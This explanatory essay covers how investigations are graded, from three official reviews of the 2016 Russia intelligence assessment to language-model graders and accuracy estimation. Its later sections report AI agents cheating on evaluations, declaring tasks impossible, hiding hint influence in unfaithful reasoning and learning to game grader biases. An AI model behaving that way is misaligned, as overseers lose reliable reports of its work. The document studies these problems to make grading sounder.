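A company should also check which items and files its graders disagree on. If they disagree on the same item across many files, the item's wording is the most likely cause, and the company should rewrite it. If they agree on most files but disagree on several items in one, that file is probably ambiguous, and the company should look more closely at any confident verdict on it.

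## What happened when several reviewers graded one judgement of intent?

In December 2016 three US agencies judged that Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, had "aspired" to help Donald Trump win that year's election. Since then the Senate Intelligence Committee, the CIA and Republicans on the House Intelligence Committee have each graded that judgement. They agree on most of the facts about how analysts produced it but not on how good it was.

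### What the agencies claimed

The U.S. Intelligence Community released the public version of the assessment, *Background to Assessing Russian Activities and Intentions in Recent US Elections*, on 6 January 2017. The CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had high confidence that Putin had ordered a campaign to undermine faith in American democracy and damage Hillary Clinton, and that he preferred Trump. They also judged that he and his government had "aspired to help President-elect Trump's election chances when possible" by discrediting Clinton. The CIA and FBI had high confidence in this judgement, but the NSA had only moderate confidence.

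Outsiders can't directly check whether Putin wanted Trump to win. Russian intelligence leaked Democratic emails and Russian state media attacked Clinton, as one would expect if he did. But Putin might have done the same if he expected Clinton to win and wanted to weaken her presidency. Trump's victory doesn't settle the matter, because leaders sometimes get results they weren't aiming for. The evidence that might separate the two explanations is largely secret.

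The most important piece of evidence was a single CIA report. It said that Putin had approved the email leak because he was "counting on" a Trump victory, according to emptywheel's *Think of the HPSCI Report as a Time Machine* (2025), a blog post critical of the House review. "Counting on" could mean that he hoped for the victory or only that he expected it. The House review raised another possibility, that the clause referred to Trump winning the Republican nomination (RealClearInvestigations, 2025). A senior CIA officer said that "five people read it five ways".

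### Three reviews

| | Senate committee | House majority | CIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ordered it | The whole committee, unanimously, in January 2017 | The Republican chairman, Devin Nunes, in 2017 | The director, John Ratcliffe, in May 2025 |
| Evidence | Source documents, and 25 interviews and hearings with over 40 officers | Over 1,000 documents and 20 interviews | CIA material already given to congressional investigators |
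| Test | Did the intelligence support each conclusion, was the tradecraft sound, and did the committee accept the conclusion? | Did the raw intelligence support the judgements, and did the analysts follow ICD 203? | Did the analysts follow ICD 203 and normal procedure? |
| Overall grade | Sound | Mostly sound, but not on Putin's intentions | Defensible, but with too much confidence in "aspired" |

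The fourth volume of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* (2020) gave the most favourable grade. The committee found no significant problems with the tradecraft and thought both sides had reasonably justified their confidence levels. Every witness said there had been no political pressure on the findings. The committee's main criticisms concerned other parts of the assessment, such as its thin history of earlier Russian interference.

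House Republicans finished their report in September 2020, but it stayed secret until July 2025. In emptywheel's outline, the first of its eight findings is that most of the assessment was sound, and the other seven criticise the judgement about Putin. The House report describes 12 of the 15 human-source reports behind that judgement as unremarkable and the other three, including the "counting on" report, as substandard. It says John Brennan, then the CIA's director, ordered those three published against the advice of veteran officers. It also accuses the analysts of omitting contrary evidence. One example, relayed by the Washington Examiner (2025), is a Putin confidant's statement that Putin "did not care who won".

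The CIA's *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference*, dated 26 June 2025, is the most mixed of the three. It praises the assessment's sourcing (173 intelligence reports and 74 open-source citations) and rates it as more rigorous than most such work. But the assessment's main authors had less than a week to write it, and colleagues at other agencies had less than two days to comment. Agency heads were unusually involved, and the Defense Intelligence Agency and the State Department's intelligence bureau took no part.

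The CIA reviewers concluded that the "aspired" judgement did not deserve high confidence. The assessment left out credible reporting that Putin was more ambivalent, including part of a report it cited for another point. On 30 December 2016, the two senior leaders of the CIA centre responsible for Russia had asked Brennan to remove the judgement because it was weakly supported and unnecessary.

The reviewers still called the overall assessment "defensible". The Japan Times (2025) fairly summarized that verdict when it reported that the CIA agreed with the earlier conclusions. Stars and Stripes (2025) reported that the memo challenged the agencies' work, which was also a fair summary of what the memo said about the process.

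### Where the reviews agree and differ

Part of the dispute concerns the Steele dossier, a private collection of unverified claims about Trump and Russia. The FBI insisted on including it in the assessment, and the CIA's analysts objected. The agencies compromised on a two-page annex to the most secret version, with a note that the analysts had not relied on the dossier.

| Agreed fact | Senate committee | House majority | CIA |
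|---|---|---|---|
| The assessment cited secret reports on Putin's intentions. | Doubts about particular sources compromised none of the conclusions. | The key report was substandard. | The key report was credible, but the authors should have said more about how the source got the information. |
| The authors did not formally compare rival explanations. | Lack of time was partly to blame, and this was not a significant fault. | This was one of the failures that cast doubt on the judgement. | This was a weakness that more time could have reduced. |
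| The CIA and FBI had high confidence, and the NSA moderate. | Both levels were justified. | High confidence rested on one reading of an unclear fragment. | Only moderate confidence fitted the standards. |
| The authors worked very quickly. | They still followed proper tradecraft. | The rush was unnecessary. | The rush made rigorous work harder. |
| The dossier was in an annex. | The analysts did not use it for any judgement. | The main text also referred to it. | That reference made it look like supporting evidence. |

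On the dossier, all three reviews could be right. The Senate committee asked the analysts whether they had relied on it, and the analysts said no. The CIA looked at the text itself, which referred readers to the annex as the fourth point supporting "aspired". A rubric with one yes-or-no question about reliance and another about the text would have recorded both answers.

### Different evidence

The reviewers disagreed partly because they had seen different evidence. The Senate committee interviewed the heads of all four agencies involved. According to the House Intelligence Committee's *Background on Development of the 2017 HPSCI Majority Staff Report* (2025), the FBI prevented House staff from interviewing about 30 key employees. House staff could read the reports that the assessment cited but could not search for others, so they could not reliably find out what it had left out.

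The Senate committee's file also had problems. To support one footnote, the FBI first supplied a summary of Steele's material, although the FBI and CIA had both said that the assessment used none of it. When the committee asked about this, the FBI withdrew the document and did not supply the correct one until January 2018. The committee treated the first document as a mistake. Other FBI documents were missing or almost entirely blacked out.

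Findings about pressure depend heavily on whom a reviewer asks. The authors told both the Senate committee and the CIA that nobody had pressured them to reach a particular conclusion. ODNI's *Russia Hoax Whistleblower Threatened, Multiple Attempts to Report Wrongdoing Were Ignored* (July 2025) contains the account of another intelligence official, who said a supervisor had tried to make them endorse the main findings. Both accounts could be true, since a supervisor might pressure a doubtful colleague and leave the authors alone.

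Access can't explain the disagreement over "counting on", though, because the House staff and the CIA reviewers both went back to the raw intelligence. The House staff thought its meaning was too uncertain to support the judgement, while the CIA reviewers found the authors' interpretation "most consistent with the raw intelligence".

### Different readings of the same standard

A small difference over that clause can change the conclusion noticeably. Suppose two graders agree that Putin's public behaviour alone makes it 60% likely that he aspired to help Trump. They also agree that the clause raises this to 95% if it means "hoping for" and leaves it at 60% if it means "expecting". If the first grader thinks there is a 60% chance that it means "hoping for", the overall probability is

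$$0.6\times0.95+0.4\times0.6=81\%.$$

If the second grader puts that chance at 20%, the result is 67%. On the US scale, the first grader would call the judgement "very likely" and the second "likely".

The reviewers also had to decide what high confidence requires. According to an annex to the assessment, high confidence "generally indicates" high-quality information from multiple sources. A reader can take this strictly, as requiring multiple sources, or leniently, since "generally" allows exceptions.

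The number of supporting sources also depends on how broad the judgement is, and that changed during drafting. In the first draft, "aspired" was part of a broader finding about three Russian goals. Several good sources supported the other two, undermining faith in democracy and damaging Clinton. The NSA and a few other participants objected to high confidence in "aspired", so it became a separate judgement. On its own, it depended mainly on the "counting on" report, Russia's public behaviour, and the reasoning that in a two-person race, harming Clinton meant helping Trump. The evidence was the same before and after the split, but a grader counting sources would have given the combined finding a higher mark.

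Splitting the judgement was right, because good evidence that Putin wanted to harm Clinton doesn't show that he expected or intended to get Trump elected.

### Graders with a stake in the answer

All the reviewers had ties or interests that could have biased them. Trump's party controlled the House committee when its staff began their report. Two sources told CBS News that Kash Patel, later Trump's FBI director, was a lead staffer there. Trump personally decided to declassify the report. Ratcliffe was a prominent supporter of Trump before running the CIA. The CIA's analysts might have wanted to please Ratcliffe, but they also had a reason to protect their agency's reputation. On the Senate committee, Democrats had an interest in confirming the assessment and Republicans in finding fault with it.

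A grade from a reviewer with a stake in the outcome is still informative, but the stake changes how much can be learned from it. Suppose a reviewer who wants to find fault reports serious problems in 95% of unsound assessments and 70% of sound ones. A report of serious problems then favours "unsound" by only about 1.4 to 1 (0.95/0.70), while a report of none favours "sound" by 6 to 1 (0.30/0.05).

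The findings that went against the reviewer's interest are therefore the most informative. The Senate committee endorsed the assessment under Republican leadership. The House majority accepted most of it, and the CIA called it defensible in a review that Ratcliffe had ordered.

Objections made before the dispute became partisan are also valuable. The NSA chose moderate confidence in December 2016, citing the small number of sources and the lack of corroboration. Its director, Mike Rogers, had interviewed with Trump the month before for the post of director of national intelligence, but told the Senate Intelligence Committee that this had no effect on his work. The leaders of the CIA's Russia centre had no such interview, and they also objected. These objections and the CIA's later review make a good case that high confidence was a mistake. The case against the "aspired" judgement itself is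 weaker, because the NSA agreed with it.

### Each side's case

ODNI's *New Evidence Uncovers Obama-Directed Creation of False Intelligence Report* (2025) presents the House report as proof of a "treasonous conspiracy" by Barack Obama and senior officials, and says they issued an assessment "they knew was false". It argues that if Putin had wanted Trump to win, he would have released the most damaging material on Clinton before the election, but he held it back. It also quotes a CIA officer who recalled that Brennan answered criticism of the dossier by asking, "Yes, but doesn't it ring true?"

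These are serious criticisms of the process, but they don't show that anyone knew the judgement was false. People can sincerely believe a claim they have supported badly. The CIA's finding that the authors' reading fitted the raw intelligence best also counts against deliberate fabrication.

House Intelligence Committee Democrats' *Memo on DNI and HPSCI report* (2025) replies that Putin "clearly favored" Trump and that several bipartisan investigations have reaffirmed this. It says the preference made sense because Trump had publicly praised Putin and invited Russia to target Clinton's emails. Emptywheel addresses the material that Putin held back by pointing to a Russian intelligence document, which claimed that the FBI's director would drag out an investigation of Clinton until the election. If Putin believed that, he may have thought more leaks unnecessary.

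emptywheel's main objection is that the House staff considered only evidence available by 29 December 2016. They therefore ignored an email, made public in July 2017, that offered Trump's son damaging material as part of the Russian government's "support for Mr. Trump". That email is relevant to what Russia wanted. But the assessment's authors didn't have it, so the House staff were right to leave it out when grading their work. A better objection is that the staff broke their own rule by using an indictment from February 2018 to argue that Russia had also worked against Trump.

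The Senate committee also mixed the question of whether the conclusions were right with the question of how well the assessment was done. Its test included whether it accepted each conclusion, and it was "reassured" by intelligence collected after the assessment. That later intelligence is a good reason to believe the conclusion but no reason to score the assessment's process higher.

### From grading to prosecution

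The argument has since moved into the courts. In 2025 the Justice Department opened a criminal investigation of Obama-era officials, the Daily Herald reported. *John Brennan likely to face prosecution in two cases* (Deese, 2026) reports that Brennan's lawyers expected charges in two investigations and that he was due before a Florida grand jury on 15 October. Brennan had sued Trump and several senior officials in July, according to Raw Story's *Trump narrowly avoids judge's wrath in 'certainly troubling' case against ex-CIA boss* (2026).

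These cases are likely to make honest grading harder, whatever their merits. Analysts who think a prosecutor may read their emails have a reason to hedge and to keep their objections out of writing. But the objections written down in December 2016 are among the best evidence about this assessment.

### Choosing the graders

A company that grades investigations of its users should choose graders who gain nothing from a particular answer. An employee whose boss approved a ban is a poor choice to grade the investigation behind it. If everyone available has a stake, the company can appoint people with opposing stakes, as the Senate committee did in effect, and have them agree on the facts before scoring separately.

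All the graders should have the whole frozen file, including any internal objections, or they will struggle to detect omissions, as the House staff did. Interviews can add to the file, but the company should give every grader the transcripts.

The company also has to settle the criteria before the graders know which case they will get. For this assessment, that would have meant deciding how many independent sources high confidence requires, whether to count them separately for each judgement, and whether evidence found later could affect the grade. Graders would still have disagreed about "counting on". One could test how much of that disagreement was political by giving the clause and its context to Russian speakers, with the names and other identifying details removed, and seeing whether they also read it five ways.

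## Can a language model do the grading?

A company that runs thousands of investigations a day can't have several people grade each one, so many teams use a language model instead. The model receives a rubric and the finished report, with or without the trace. It returns a score for each item in the rubric, usually with reasons.

*Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes a typical design. CAISI tests AI models for the government and wanted to find agents that had cheated on its tests. It gives three models the agent's full trace, some background on the task, and a rubric with examples of what does and doesn't count as cheating. Each model returns a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification, and the numbers of the relevant messages. CAISI averages the three confidences and counts 5 or more as a detection,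 so scores of 8, 6 and 2 would count even though one model's confidence was low.

### Grading without the trace

*GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) shows how far a grader without the trace can go wrong, using an example from a simulated company. An AI agent had to find out whether anyone had created a wiki page involving an employee called Jamie on a certain day. The page existed, but the agent answered that it didn't and named a colleague's page instead. It never opened the page that would have proved it wrong.

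Flynt showed two leading models, Kimi-K2.6 and ChatGPT-5.5, the question and an agent's answer, but not the trace or the right answer. They scored the agent's answer 0.90 and 0.85 out of 1. Kimi credited the agent with checking "all Confluence activity on that date" (Confluence is the wiki software), although without the trace it had no evidence of what the agent had checked.

GroundEval doesn't use a model to grade. A person approves a list of the places an agent must look before it claims that something doesn't exist, and software compares the agent's trace with that list. Here the answer scored 0 and the search scored 0.273. The search counts for 70% of the total for this kind of question, so the combined score was 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 0.273 = 0.191.

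The software had the trace and the right answer and the models had neither, so the comparison isn't fair. But it shows how little a grader can learn about a search from prose. Incomplete searches may even make answers worse. On 39 questions of this kind, the agent's answers scored 0.36 with search tools and 0.49 with no tools, when it could only guess.

Companies should use software to check whether an agent opened every earlier conversation. But software can't check places that nobody thought to list, and evidence doesn't appear as a search if it reaches the agent outside a logged tool call, such as in text pasted into its instructions.

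### PentestJudge and its tree of questions

Other items need judgement, and for these a model has to read the trace. *PentestJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models do this on penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break into a system. The user in the running example may have been carrying one out. An AI agent tried to take control of a practice network, making 138 tool calls on average.

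Human experts helped write a rubric in the form of a tree. The top level is the quality of the whole test, which divides into objectives, operational security (such as checking for monitoring software) and tradecraft (such as trying several methods before giving up). These divide further until each branch ends in a yes-or-no question, such as whether the agent left a certain machine alone. The score for each branch is the weighted average of the scores below it.

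The judge receives one question at a time and has tools to search the trace and keep notes. The table uses the F-score to compare some of the judges' answers with an expert's.

| Judge | Overall | Objectives | Operational security | Tradecraft | Cost per trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.79 | $8.95 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.80 | $5.15 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.66 | $1.81 |
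| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.60 | $0.82 |
| Random answers | 0.49 | | | | |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best overall, agreeing with the expert on 85% of questions. But most of the rubric's questions were about objectives, and it did far worse than GPT-4.1 on operational security. A company that wants a process score would probably prefer GPT-4.1, or could give each kind of question to the model that answers it best.

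Some judges made mistakes like those of a careless investigator. One rule put an account called "vagrant" off limits. Several weaker judges read a handful of tool calls, didn't see the name, and decided that the agent had complied, even though they had left over a hundred calls unread. Better judges searched for the name. When asked whether an agent had repeated any scans, Claude Sonnet 4 failed the agent for scanning too little. Caldwell and colleagues fixed errors like this by wording the questions more precisely.

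The experiment covered only three traces, and today's models are much stronger than these judges. Caldwell and colleagues also report that similarly skilled experts never disagreed when grading the same trace. Doctors reviewing patients' records agree far less often. Much of the difference may be because the experts answered narrow questions whose answers were in the log, but three traces are too few to be sure.

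### Slack's Critic

Slack's *Streamlining Security Investigations with Agents* describes three kinds of agent that investigate security alerts. A Director decides what to ask, four Experts search different data sources, and a Critic grades the Experts' findings. The Critic can open any tool call that an Expert cites, read the result and check whether the Expert had suitable tools. In one investigation, an Expert judged that a program was handling its credentials securely, but the Critic noticed a credential in a command line, and the Director turned the investigation towards that problem.

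Slack's *Managing context in long-run agentic applications* gives the Critic's scores for 170,000 findings.

| Score | Label | Meaning | Share of findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9–1.0 | Trustworthy | Several sources support it and none contradicts it | 37.7% |
| 0.7–0.89 | Highly plausible | One source corroborates it | 25.4% |
| 0.5–0.69 | Plausible | The evidence is mixed | 11.1% |
| 0.3–0.49 | Speculative | The evidence is poor | 10.4% |
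| 0–0.29 | Misguided | There is no evidence, or the Expert misread it | 15.4% |

About 26% of findings fell below "plausible". The Experts may make many unsupported claims, or the Critic may be too harsh. People would have to grade a sample of the same findings to tell which.

Slack acknowledges that one model checking others could give false assurance. It uses a stronger model for the Critic and tells the Critic to judge only the findings it is given. The Critic then builds a timeline from the credible findings and drops any that don't fit. Slack argues that an invented finding can survive this only if it fits the evidence better than the real observations it competes with. This protects reasonably well against a model's inventions, but less well against a subject who lies. An intruder's story about a client is meant to be coherent, so the Critic could drop the finding that exposes it.

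### Transcript review in government

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found that traces can change what a result means. Its *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* examines 6,390 attempts by nine models at hacking exercises. A pass rate treats all failures alike, but one agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and several others often gave up and declared the task impossible.

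CAISI found the opposite problem, in which agents passed without doing the work. On one set of hacking challenges, its graders caught agents using solutions found online, GPT-5 three times and o3 once. *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that the graders became much more reliable once they knew the intended solution. When a user's intent is unknown, nobody can give the grader an intended solution, and the closest substitute is the rubric's list of required checks.

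In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that scores based only on outcomes can misstate an agent's ability, fail to predict how it will do in real use, and hide dangerous actions. Their main example is a test in which agents act as customer-service staff for an airline. They used model graders to help find faulty tasks, then checked each one by hand. Of the 50 tasks, 25 had errors, such as an answer key that contradicted the airline's policy. Across 13 models, agents completed an average of 20.8% of tasks on all five attempts when the faulty tasks were included, and 40.0% when they were removed.

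The search started with tasks that agents almost always failed, so removing them was bound to raise the average. The result therefore depends on the manual check that those tasks were faulty. The logs also showed that customers talked GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the policy roughly four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, though the two had similar scores.

Critics object that model graders need grading too, and that each new grader would need another. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for a specific behaviour in a log is much easier than acting well over thousands of steps. PentestJudge supports this for questions like "did the agent touch this account?" The argument is less convincing for omissions, such as failing to consider the student.

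### Presentation, length and family ties

Model graders also respond to features unrelated to quality. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five models on pairs of answers that deserved a tie. In some pairs the answers differed only in formatting, such as headings and bullet points, and in others one answer was about 2.8 times as long. The paper measures bias as the share of pairs in which the model chose the formatted or longer answer, minus the share in which it chose the other.

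| Grader | Bias towards formatting | Bias towards length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 |

To check whether formatting makes an answer easier to read, two people judged 30 of the pairs. They preferred the formatted answer 57% of the time, while every model except GPT-4o preferred it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs. The models handled length better when the shorter answer was incomplete, choosing the full one at least 88% of the time.

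These are all older models, and the biases vary so much between them that a company has to test its own grader. Soumik found that the order of the answers hardly mattered any more, but *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that the order still swayed some models that grade images as well as text.

*MM-JudgeBias* also found that models tended to favour their own answers. In Soumik's tests, preferences between model families followed a less clear pattern. An agent and its grader often come from the same company, so any such bias is worth measuring before relying on the scores.

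Variation between a judge's repeated scores is a fairly small problem, at least for narrow questions. Caldwell and colleagues ran each judge five times and found margins of error on the F-scores from 0.02 to 0.10, which is still enough to obscure the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1. They concluded that a majority vote among one model's repeated answers would help little, since a model that misreads a question will usually misread it again.

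### How a stated verdict sways a grader

People grade a decision differently once they know how it turned out, and models have a similar weakness. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, had four models grade other agents' work. The graders could read the full trace, run code and query databases. The researchers then added a one-sentence false claim that an expert had already reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite verdict. This overturned up to 40% of a grader's correct verdicts. Even a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work overturned about 10%.

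The graders often had the right evidence but still reached the wrong verdict. One confirmed that an agent had copied all 200 rows of a database, then gave the agent a failing grade anyway. In the two Claude models, 67% and 75% of the harmful reversals were of this kind. These two models also reversed more often when they had investigated for longer, so telling them to look harder may not help, though the pattern may only reflect that harder cases take longer.

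With a one-line warning not to defer to earlier verdicts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed fewer of its verdicts in response to a note that contradicted them. The share of correct verdicts it reversed fell from 18% to 5%, and the share of wrong verdicts it corrected fell from 30% to 12%. Suppose a grader would be right on 80 of 100 files, and each file contains a note that contradicts its verdict. Without the warning, it loses about 14 correct verdicts and gains 6, leaving 72. With the warning, it loses 4 and gains about 2, leaving 78, which is still fewer than the 80 it would get right if the notes were removed.

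Real notes are right more often than that, and Brown and colleagues argue against hiding them from graders. Their argument makes sense when the grader is judging whether a task succeeded, because an earlier reviewer may know something useful. But a process score doesn't depend on the outcome, so the company can safely remove earlier verdicts from the file too. A reviewer who has spotted something can use the note to ask the grader to check it, without saying what it proves. In the experiments, such requests moved the grader much less than assertions did.

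Slack's system may be exposed to this problem. Every agent sees the Director's journal, and in the example Slack published, the Director entered a preliminary assessment of "false positive" more than five minutes before it entered a review of the Experts' findings. That assessment was correct, but if the Director's first impression were wrong, the same kind of entry could sway the Critic.

### Does the written reasoning explain the verdict?

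Many agents write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text may not show how they reached their verdict. Researchers call the reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the answer, and they often test this by adding a hint to the question. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes an experiment in which the hint was a line such as "the answer is C". Models usually chose C and justified it, but almost never mentioned the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that reasoning models disclosed their reliance on hints less than 20% of the time.

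In an investigation, the hint could be a colleague's comment that the user "looks like an intruder". The agent might raise its probability that the user is an intruder because of the comment, but attribute the increase to the scanning scripts.

Some models produce private thinking as well as a visible answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that when the thinking acknowledged the influence of a misleading hint, the answer left this out 55.4% of the time. In 11.8% of the cases where a hint had an influence, neither the thinking nor the answer mentioned it. Logging the thinking therefore reveals many of the influences that the answer omits, but not all of them.

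*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) separates three properties of reasoning. Reasoning is sufficient if it determines the answer, complete if it includes everything in the prompt that affected the answer, and necessary if changing it would change the answer. A model that settles on a verdict and then writes a good argument for it can produce reasoning that is sufficient but not necessary.

Written reasoning seems to be more reliable when the model needs it to work out the answer. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) reproduced this effect in eleven models, though only with simple hints. A model may well need written reasoning to combine dozens of items of evidence, but it could easily guess "intruder" without any. Faithful reasoning also isn't a sign of an accurate answer, since *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between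 unfaithful reasoning and wrong answers.

Asking an agent to judge its own conduct afterwards is unreliable. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tested tried to cheat at least some of the time, and the models often didn't mention it in their reasoning. When AISI asked them about it later, they described their behaviour as wrong less than half the time.

A company can test how much the colleague's comment influenced an AI agent by running the investigation several times with the comment and several times without it. If the agent's average estimate of the probability of an intruder is 60% with the comment and 24% without it, the comment made the difference, whatever reasons the agent gave. A human investigator who has already read the comment can't be tested this way.

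A verdict can be well supported even if the written reasoning didn't produce it. The grader should treat the reasoning as an argument and check it against the logged evidence.

### What an agent learns from its grader

Caldwell and colleagues suggest using judges' scores to train security agents. This training rewards whatever raises the score, so if the grader gives higher scores for headings and length, the agent can learn to add them. It will then look more thorough and score higher, whether or not its investigations improve.

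A company that trains an agent with a grader can keep other graders, including people, out of the training and have them score the agent's work too. If only the training grader's scores rise, the agent has probably learned to satisfy that grader rather than to investigate better.

### Making a model grader more reliable

The grader should give no credit for a step unless the log proves that it took place, as in CliniCARE-Bench. The sceptical judge in SIR-Bench, a test of security-investigation agents, follows a similar rule. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends making graders cite the relevant passage, because they sometimes report things that aren't in the trace. However, requiring evidence does little to stop a stated verdict from swaying the grader. In Brown and colleagues' experiments, a checklist that required evidence for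 each criterion reduced harmful reversals only from 18% to 16%.

A citation also has to support the claim. *Building Evaluation Probes into Agentic AI*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes using language models to grade each citation on three questions. NIST keeps the answers in an audit trail.

- **Does the source support the claim?** It supports a claim that the user gave a deadline, but not that the client is a bank.
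- **Does the report convey the source's full message?** It doesn't if the user went on to say that the client must not find out.
- **Is the source strong enough?** Not if the claim is that the user is an authorised tester.

People should grade a sample of the same files without seeing the model's scores. Dubois and colleagues advise including files in which the model found nothing wrong. Suppose the model flags 50 of 1,000 investigations as unsound, and people confirm 45 of them. Its flags are 90% accurate, but if 5% of the other 950 investigations are also unsound, it has missed about 48, more than it found. The company should repeat the check whenever it changes the model, because another model may apply the same rubric differently.

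Using a panel of models from different companies reduces the effect of any one model's leniency towards related models. CAISI also used disagreements between its graders to find unclear rules. But four of Soumik's five models strongly favoured formatted answers, so a majority vote would have favoured them too. Converting every report to the same plain format before grading would remove the difference in formatting.

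Finally, a company can test its graders with traces it has altered, as *BabelJudge* (2026) does. For example, it could delete the search for linked accounts from a good investigation, leave the report's claim that the search was done, and check that the grade falls. It could also add repeated steps to the original, which should never raise the grade.

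## Can accuracy be estimated without an answer key?

A grader scores how an investigator worked, but a company also wants to know how often its investigators' verdicts are right. It can sometimes estimate this across many cases without learning the truth about any real user. It can look at how often investigators agree, plant cases whose answers it knows, reward investigators for predicting one another's verdicts, or check whether an investigator's answers are consistent. Each method relies on assumptions, and most fail when all the investigators make the same mistake.

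### Inferring accuracy from agreement

Suppose two investigators separately label the same accounts "intruder" or "harmless". Each is right with probability *p*, whoever the user is, and they make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong. If they agree on 82% of accounts,

$$p^2+(1-p)^2=0.82,$$

which has two solutions, 0.9 and 0.1. Investigators who are nearly always wrong would agree as often as investigators who are nearly always right, so the company has to assume that its own do better than chance. If so, each is right 90% of the time.

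Two investigators aren't enough if their accuracies differ, because one who was always right and one who was right 82% of the time would also agree on 82% of accounts. Three are enough. If $A_{12}$ is the share of accounts on which investigators 1 and 2 agree, and so on, then

$$2p_1-1=\sqrt{\frac{(2A_{12}-1)(2A_{13}-1)}{2A_{23}-1}}.$$

If the three pairs of investigators agree 86%, 77% and 74% of the time, the right-hand side is 0.9, so investigator 1 is right 95% of the time. The same calculation gives 90% and 80% for investigators 2 and 3.

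*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a more general method, developed for errors in patients' records. It gives each observer a separate error rate for each true answer, so it can represent an investigator who is good at spotting intruders but bad at clearing testers. The calculation starts with a guess about whether each user is an intruder, such as the majority verdict, and estimates each investigator's error rates as if the guesses were right. It then uses those rates to recalculate the probability that each user is an intruder, giving reliable investigators more weight. These two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing.

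*Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) proved that methods of this kind find the correct accuracies for yes-or-no questions when there are enough cases and errors are independent. With limited data, the estimates can be unrealistic. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* warns that the classical version of Dawid and Skene's method often produces error rates of exactly 0 or 1, which few investigators have.

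### When investigators make the same mistakes

Independent errors are hard to believe in when everyone reads the same log. Some intruders leave nothing in it that a tester wouldn't also leave, and two careful investigators will both call such a user harmless. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, the rate of agreement becomes

$$A=1-2p(1-p)(1-\rho).$$

The same 82% agreement can then mean very different things.

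| Correlation between errors | Accuracy implied by 82% agreement |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 0.21 | 87% |
| 0.39 | 82% |
| 0.56 | 71% |
| 0.64 | 50% |

In the last row, the investigators do no better than a coin toss. Agreement alone can't show which row applies.

Medical researchers have the same problem when they evaluate diagnostic tests for a disease that no test detects perfectly. They use latent-class models, which treat the patient's true condition as an unobserved variable. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* explains that two tests' errors may be correlated because both tests measure the same biomarker or both miss mild cases. Ignoring this correlation biases the estimates of accuracy.

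Researchers can add the dependence to the model, but they may not have enough data. Three yes-or-no tests can produce eight combinations of results, which give seven independent frequencies. A model with independent errors already has seven unknowns: how often each test detects the disease, how often each correctly clears a healthy patient, and how common the disease is. Any term for dependence adds an eighth. *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* (Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe, 2021) describes this as too little information for a unique estimate. A fourth test helps, but only if the researchers know roughly which tests are likely to err together.

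### How strongly do language models' errors correlate?

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied over 350 models and found that models from different developers often make the same mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

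Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two chatbot answers and compared their choices with trusted labels. On one dataset, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were 92% accurate on average, and the correlation between their errors was 0.56. On another, their accuracy was 71% and the correlation was 0.60. By the formula above, two such models would agree on about 84% of the second dataset. Anyone who assumed their errors were independent would infer from that agreement that they were 91% accurate.

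Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the labels, since a wrong label makes every model that answered correctly appear to have made the same error. Hossain and colleagues changed up to 10% of the labels at random and found little effect on the correlation, but their models were weaker and made many more real errors.

Correlated errors also make a panel less informative than its size suggests. With *n* judges, the equivalent number of independent ones is roughly

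$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

Hossain and colleagues made ten judges out of five weaker models by giving each model two different prompts. The correlation between the judges' errors was 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found that nine models from seven families were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges when judging whether one sentence followed from another. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Dawid and Skene's method and a scheme that weighted votes by accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

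A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the correct answer, but the vote couldn't identify which one.

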